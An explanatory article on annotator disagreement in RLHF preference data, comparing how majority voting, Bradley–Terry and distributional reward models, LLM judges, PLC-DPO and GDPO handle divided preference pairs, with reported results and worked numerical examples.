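Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotator mistakes. The table supports this only in part. It has no category for an annotator who misread a response or clicked the wrong button, and such slips cannot be detected from the text of the pair. Responses also often differ in length when annotators agree, so a difference in length does not prove that length caused a disagreement. The last row counts factual errors and broken output, which some annotators may have missed, and the resulting labels could be mistakes. Three of the researchers also classified only 50 new pairs from each dataset, so a share of 20% has a standard error of about six points.

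Still, the table makes it hard to believe that most dissenting labels are random flips. Many of the causes of disagreement also have little to do with moral or political values. When a prompt is unclear, for example, two annotators may interpret it differently and each choose the right response for their interpretation, and the best response might be to ask the user what they meant.

Some labels may not express any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. Answers of this last kind are not errors, but they do not represent a minority view either.

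### Reward models and judges miss the split

Developers often combine several labels into a majority vote before training, which removes the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on combined helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2, which run from 1 to 5. The model rated the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

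Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models were no better than guessing at identifying strongly divided pairs, even when trained on every individual label. They treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement and measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agree. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2.

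The Bradley–Terry loss is calibrated only with enough data and a flexible enough model. A single reward gap also cannot distinguish indifference from strong disagreement, since both can produce a gap near zero. DPO relies on the same likelihood and probably has the same weakness, although Zhang and colleagues tested reward models, not DPO policies.

Distributional reward models, which predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward, worked better. A high variance means people are likely to disagree about the response. These models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy at predicting preferences. A version that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 0.65, which is better than guessing but still too unreliable for deciding which individual labels to keep.

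Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a potentially harmful request, it favored the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When such a judge compares robust losses, a method that erases a minority preference may score as well as one that preserves it, or may even score better.

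### Should the majority count as the truth?

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that Hölder-DPO's definition of robustness takes the majority opinion in the dataset as the true target and treats minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity and following instructions, where they expect most people to share an implicit standard. But they call disregarding minority voices inappropriate and potentially harmful in opinion formation and deliberative dialogue, where they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups. Their estimate that about 25% of HH-RLHF is mislabeled depends on the same assumption.

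They describe this position as utilitarian, but majority rule and utilitarianism can give different answers. If 70% of people gain 1 unit from response A and 30% gain 5 units from response B, A wins the vote while B produces more than twice the total benefit. Preference labels usually don't capture this difference because they record only which response each annotator prefers.

Following the majority has a practical advantage when a model knows nothing about its user. If 70% of users prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. A model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Matching the population's preferences makes sense when the aim is to represent a range of opinion, but it is less likely to please an unknown individual. The majority also deserves more weight when the question has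 a correct answer that some annotators got wrong.

The exceptions for toxicity and instruction following are open to doubt. Refusals and safety are common causes of disagreement in MultiPref, and people who agree that a model should follow instructions still disagree about length and format. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the line between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a dataset with three annotators per post. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes a classifier overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. However, the results cover only one dataset and one family of models, and a 2–1 vote could also mean that one annotator misread the post.

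Advocates of pluralistic methods argue that a model should not learn a single preference for everyone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats differences between people as part of what the model should learn, not as noise to average away. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that several responses to the same prompt can be acceptable. In the 70–30 example, many of those who chose B might also have found A acceptable. A forced choice does not record this, so it can make a mild difference in taste look like a conflict.

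Keeping minority preferences can mean different things in practice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, one response covers the range of reasonable views. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked, and a distributional model produces views in the proportions found in a population. The paper also raises the question of whose judgments should define success. Annotators may not be representative of users, so a 70–30 split among annotators could be an even split among users.

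### What the alternatives need

Each alternative requires different data and does something different with a divided pair.

| Approach | Data needed | Result for a 70–30 pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on every label | ideally several labels per pair | a 70% preference, given enough data |
| Distributional reward model | several labels per pair, ideally graded | an average reward gap and a measure of disagreement |
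| Group-specific training | annotator identities or group membership | a separate preference for each group |
| PLC-DPO's tied state | one label per pair | a preference closer to 50% |
| Group distributional preference optimization | the belief behind each preference and a target share for each belief | both views, in the target proportions |

Collecting several labels for a pair shows how divided annotators are, but a small panel can easily mislead. If annotators split 70–30 on a pair, four independent annotators will all agree about 25% of the time, and three will all agree 37% of the time. More labels can also limit how much disagreement random errors could explain. If 98% of labels agree on some recognizable type of pair, the rate of random flips there cannot exceed 2%. If errors are equally likely on all pairs, they then cannot explain a 70–30 split elsewhere.

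Individual annotators' labels need to be published as well as collected. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally included only combined labels, and the public version of HelpSteer2 also excluded pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and published the individual labels.

Knowing which annotator gave each label helps explain the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. Someone who consistently chooses the shorter response probably likes short responses, whereas random slips show no such pattern. However, an annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines can be just as consistent, so a pattern does not always reflect a preference.

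Asking the same people twice is a more direct test. If 70% have a settled preference for A and 30% for B, everyone will repeat their first choice. If everyone prefers A but 30% of labels are random errors, the two answers will match 58% of the time. But a mismatch does not always mean one answer was wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the same annotator may judge differently at different times, and people without a settled preference will also change their answers.

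A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can use DPO to train a separate model for each group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested this with four base models and measured how often a model's top answer matched the group's most common answer. The match rate rose for every group, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened.

Some methods try to work without group labels. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) infers the shares of different groups from pairwise comparisons, but acknowledges that the problem is ill-conditioned, so the method needs additional assumptions to arrive at an answer. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces DPO's single preference strength with a learned distribution of strengths and reports that this better preserves subgroup preferences. If all the strengths are positive, though, annotators in this model still rank the responses in the same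 order and differ only in how strongly they prefer one to another.

PLC-DPO needs no extra labels for its tied state, because it calculates that state's weight from the policy's own margins. To test the method on ties, Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data, while RE-PO won 51.6%. The added ties more than doubled PLC-DPO's lead over DPO.

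However, a pair that divides annotators is not a tie, and PLC-DPO's tie weights barely distinguish pairs with disagreement from those without. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them recorded a tie. Even if the method identified a 70–30 pair as divided, the tie loss would pull its margin toward zero, removing the majority's preference along with the minority's. Cho and colleagues warn against using these weights to audit the data.

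### Group distributional preference optimization

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, designed group distributional preference optimization (GDPO) to make a model express a group's views in the right proportions. The model first generates a belief b about the prompt x, such as "very bad job", and then a response y that expresses it:

π(y|x) = Σ π(b|x) · π(y|b, x), summed over all beliefs b.

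The loss has two parts, one for each step. One trains the model to produce each belief as often as the group holds it, using the KL divergence from the target shares and the usual log-likelihood of the belief. The other is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. A response praising a policy and one criticizing it can then both be preferred, each under a different belief.

Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions and answers into short dialogues and took the target shares from survey results in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the survey results for Pythia-2.8B (lower is better). DPO and GDPO both start from the supervised fine-tuned model.

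| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moves the model away from the survey results because it amplifies preferences the starting model already learned. Suppose the starting model produces response A 70% of the time and DPO then learns a 70% preference for A. Even with β = 1, the trained model produces A 84% of the time, and a smaller β raises that figure.

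Yao and colleagues also point out that DPO's margins for minority preferences are negative and keep falling during training. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because even when DPO fits the preferences on a 70–30 pair perfectly, the margin is +0.85 for the majority's labels and therefore −0.85 for the minority's.

GDPO matches the target mix of beliefs more reliably than it writes responses that fit the stated belief. With Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of responses contained the opinion the model had just stated, though DPO did worse, at 39% to 47%. Training with each part of the loss separately showed that the part that matches the target shares is what improves the mix of beliefs. GDPO also had the lowest distance of the three methods on Amazon movie reviews, where the belief was a star rating.

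Survey answers and star ratings record the belief explicitly, but most preference datasets do not. Yao and colleagues suggest using stance-detection software to infer the missing beliefs. Their approach also requires a separate model for each group. GDPO does not correct labeling errors. If a developer sets the target shares by counting recorded labels, and 20% of those labels were flipped at random, a view that 5% of people hold will appear in 23% of the model's answers.
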